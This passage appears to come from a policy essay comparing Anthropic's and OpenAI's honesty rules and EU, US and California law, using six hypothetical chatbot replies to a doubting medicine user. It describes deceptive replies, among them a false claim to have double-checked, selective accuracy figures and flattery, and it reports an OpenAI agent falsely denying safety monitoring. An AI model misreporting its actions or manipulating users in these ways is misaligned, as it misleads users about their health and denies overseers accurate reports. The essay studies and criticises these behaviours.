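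Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the model has to earn trust and should be forthright about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions. It should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The "should" is useful because it covers cases like that of a woman who intends to take both medicines whatever anyone tells her, but who still needs to hear that kidney trouble could change the answer.

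How much the model should hedge is less clear. OpenAI's 2024 draft ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. That order is sensible but doesn't settle when to hedge. Suppose the first four outcomes score 1, 0.8, 0 and −1 points. If a confident wrong answer scores −3, the model does best by hedging when its chance of being right is between about 56 and 91 percent. If a confident wrong answer scores −1.2, the model should never hedge. Both scales fit OpenAI's ranking but would lead to very different advice about medicines.

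OpenAI revised the document twice more in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In October the company reorganised the whole text around five values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as including being truthful about what the model does and is unsure of. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear and should approach questions objectively, though it may take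 a side when asked.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes new guidance from OpenAI that the model may raise overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, but must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. The model could therefore ask the doubting user whether she has considered what three more weeks of illness would mean. It could not keep pressing her on the assumption that she would agree with it once she calmed down.

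### The six replies under both sets of rules

The table applies the constitution and the Model Spec to the six replies. The verdicts are inferences from the rules, since neither company discusses these examples.

| Reply | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| A: official leaflet | Allowed | Allowed |
| B: accuracy on such questions | Allowed | Allowed |
| C: overall accuracy only | Forbidden as selective framing | Forbidden as a misleading omission |
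| D: false claim to have checked | Forbidden as a lie | Forbidden as a lie about the model's actions |
| E: flattery and popularity | Forbidden, since neither is relevant to the medicines | Flattery forbidden, popularity less clear |
| F: sincere but inaccurate explanation | Falls short of an aim, but not a lie | Largely unaddressed |

The companies agree about the first four replies. Both count C as a form of dishonesty, which is stricter than most people's view of a flattering statistic. But their rules govern the model's conduct. If Anthropic or OpenAI had run both tests and given the model only the 98 percent figure, the model could quote it in good faith, and the company would be responsible for the deception.

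The rules are weakest on Reply F. Askell and colleagues want the reasoning that Claude shows to reflect the reasoning that produced its answer. A model that can't observe its own workings can't reliably do this, even if it is sincere. OpenAI comes closest to a workable rule in the part of the October 2026 text about memory. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model must not claim to have stored, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has. If OpenAI extended this rule to reasoning, the model could no longer say "I compared the active ingredients" unless it had some record of doing so. The memory rule already applies to a promise to check both leaflets from now on, if the model says it has saved that instruction without knowing whether it has.

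The two companies differ more over who can override the rules. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude restrict what it discusses or give it another name, but not turn it against its users through dishonest persuasion. OpenAI gives each principle a level of authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* notes that the February 2025 version put "Do not lie" at user level, where OpenAI says users or developers can explicitly override principles. Users need this for role-play and fiction. But if a pharmacy app ordered its model to say it had double-checked when it hadn't, the order would presumably violate OpenAI's separate commitment not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. It is odd that the protection would come from that commitment rather than from the rule about lying.

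The new Model Spec has a section on human oversight that bears on the case of the pharmacist who approves a hospital's prescriptions. KIberblick reports that the model must make errors and risks visible and must not get round monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz adds that the model should flag its disagreements with decisions. A model may therefore report that the pharmacist's approvals are causing delays. It is less clear whether the model may campaign to end them, since a campaign made of true statements wouldn't obviously count as getting round oversight.

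### Where the disclosure test fails

Anthropic's warning sign works well for some replies. Reply D would stop working at once if the model told the woman, "I haven't checked this, but I'm going to say that I have, because it will reassure you." Reply C would become reply B, because admitting the omission means revealing the 90 percent figure. The leaflet would be just as persuasive if the model added that it had sent the link to change her mind.

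Flattery is less affected by disclosure. If the model said, "I complimented you because people listen more to those who compliment them," she might be amused and like the model even more for its frankness. Many users don't mind flattery, so a model could be quite comfortable disclosing it, even though the compliment gives her no information about her medicines.

Disclosure also doesn't make influence harmless. The people who guessed the value of coin jars knew their advisers gained from high estimates but still gave the advice too much weight.

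The test fails on Reply F for a different reason. If the model doesn't know that its explanation differs from its real process, it can't disclose the difference and has nothing to feel uncomfortable about. The same is true of a habit that training produced because raters found it reassuring.

The test also depends on what the model would be comfortable with, which training shapes. If raters rewarded flattery, training could produce a model that flatters people and is comfortable doing so. The test can raise false alarms too. A tactful doctor who gives the good news first might feel awkward explaining why, despite not having manipulated anyone.

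Askell and colleagues treat failing the disclosure test as a warning sign, not as the definition of manipulation, so these cases don't refute the test. But they do mean that passing it is only weak evidence that an influence isn't manipulative. Researchers could make the test more demanding by disclosing the influence to a random half of users and checking whether it still works, and whether it still works as well for wrong answers as for right ones.

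### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a target and acknowledges that the company's models don't always meet it. Constantin points out that OpenAI reported its agent's false denial about safety monitoring only a week before publishing the October version. That denial broke the rule that models must be truthful about their actions.

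OpenAI published early measurements with the February 2025 version of the Model Spec. On a set of difficult prompts, its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system of May 2024 had. OpenAI acknowledged that part of the difference might come from changes in the rules rather than in the models.

Outsiders have also tried to measure how well models follow their developers' published rules. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) took more than 100 statements from these rules, generated prompts to test each one on 16 models from six developers, and had models judge the replies. At a minimum, they expected a company's model to satisfy the company's own rules when judged by the company's own models. Even by this lenient standard, they found systematic inconsistencies, with compliance gaps of up to 20 percent.

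In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for problems in the rules themselves. They wrote scenarios that force a model to choose between two legitimate values, and gave them to 12 leading models. In more than 70,000 scenarios, the models behaved very differently from one another. OpenAI's models were 5 to 13 times as likely to break the Model Spec frequently in the scenarios with the most disagreement, probably because the text gives poor guidance on hard cases and models fill the gaps in different ways. This makes Mowshowitz's main complaint about the October 2026 version more serious. He finds that many of its new examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach the model how to handle hard cases.

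Both audits date from 2025, and newer models may do better. But a judge who reads only the conversation can't detect replies C and D, which is a more lasting weakness. An auditor would need the log of the system's actions and the developer's test results to catch those, and some way of tracing how the model reached its answer to catch F.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act is the law that comes closest to banning manipulation by name. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For its main rule on manipulation to apply, four things must be true:

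1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which gives people accurate information and respects their autonomy. Replies A and B fail the first condition.

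Reply D plausibly meets the first three conditions. The model deceived the woman about something that mattered to her decision, and she took a medicine she would not otherwise have taken. But she was not harmed, and harm was unlikely because the answer was correct. If her conversation were the only one, Article 5 would not apply. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the law covers harm in the process only when it leads to a harmful outcome.

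A regulator would look at the system's behaviour across many users, where the case is stronger. Suppose 10,000 people doubt the model's answers about combining medicines, and a tenth of those answers are wrong. If saying "I have double-checked" persuades one in five of the people who were right to doubt, 200 of them will take a combination they should have avoided. Whether this makes significant harm reasonably likely depends on how dangerous the combinations are. It probably would if they involved a blood thinner, but it might not if they involved only two mild painkillers.

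The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but the rule also covers techniques that only have the effect of distorting behaviour, and under the Act's preamble the company need not have intended significant harm. In its guidelines, the Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone wanting it to, for instance because training on human feedback rewarded them. D could arise this way, so a developer could not defend itself just by pointing out that nobody had programmed the lie.

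The other replies are less likely to fall under Article 5. C could fall under it for the same reason as D if the missing figure concealed a serious danger. A compliment would rarely impair anyone's judgement appreciably. To apply the article to F, a regulator would have to treat a sincere but false explanation as a deceptive technique, which is possible but would strain the meaning of the term. A second rule in the same article bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, and worry about a prescription is not one of the listed vulnerabilities.

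### False claims about accuracy

Consumer law has a much lower threshold. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't need to prove serious harm or intent to deceive, and even a literally true claim can mislead. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them.

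One of the FTC's cases closely resembles reply C. Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI system had written a text, and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, the company had built the tool for academic writing, and independent tests found it only 53 percent accurate on general text, barely better than chance. The FTC's order forbids Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. An accuracy figure like the one in reply C therefore has to hold for the uses customers will reasonably have in mind. "98 percent on medical questions" could be deceptive in an advertisement aimed at people who take several medicines, even though it is true.

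Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a system that summarises patients' records, and claimed that it produced fewer than one severe error per 100,000. The Texas attorney general concluded that this was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing, but in a 2024 settlement it agreed to explain to customers what such figures mean and how it calculates them. This is a modest remedy but the right kind, because a hospital that knows how a company counts errors can judge whether the figure applies to its own patients.

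European consumer law similarly bars companies from misleading consumers by the way they present information, even if the information is correct. But the rule applies only if the practice affects what the law calls a transactional decision, such as whether to buy a product or keep it. Reply C might persuade the woman to renew her subscription, which would be a transactional decision. Her decision to take two medicines she already owns probably wouldn't count.

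In the Workado and Pieces cases, people at the companies wrote the marketing claims. It is less certain how far these laws cover what a model writes in conversation. The best precedent is a 2024 case in British Columbia, Canada, in which Jake Moffatt took Air Canada to a tribunal after its chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812. It also saw no reason why he should have known to check the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website.

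That reasoning would apply to reply D, since a company that offers a system to the public could be answerable when the system falsely reports having checked something. But Air Canada's chatbot was describing Air Canada's own fares. The case is weaker for a general-purpose model that gives advice about someone else's medicines under a notice that it can make mistakes, and courts could reasonably disagree about it. In reply E, a regulator could check the factual claim "Millions of people trust me", but not the compliment beside it. Sincerity excuses reply F on Noggle's account, but the FTC does not need to show intent, so sincerity would be no defence if F's explanation was false and mattered to the user.

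### Claims to be a professional

A model can also gain users' trust by presenting itself as a member of a profession. In a similar case, the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC found that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

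California has gone further for health care. Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, applies the state's existing bans on posing as a licensed health professional to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. Neither their advertising nor their systems' replies may use titles, letters or phrases that suggest a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use is a separate violation, and the state's health licensing boards can enforce the law.

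This law covers replies that the AI Act would probably miss, because a violation doesn't require harm. "Speaking as your pharmacist, I can assure you it's safe" would violate it even if the answer was right. None of the six replies violates it as written. B mentions pharmacists as the people who tested the model, and would be a problem only if it suggested that one of them had reviewed the woman's question. D is closer to a violation than it looks, because "I have double-checked" names no profession, but "our clinical team has double-checked" would imply that licensed people vouch for the answer. A company whose model said this without such a team could face a complaint from the board that licenses the woman's pharmacist.
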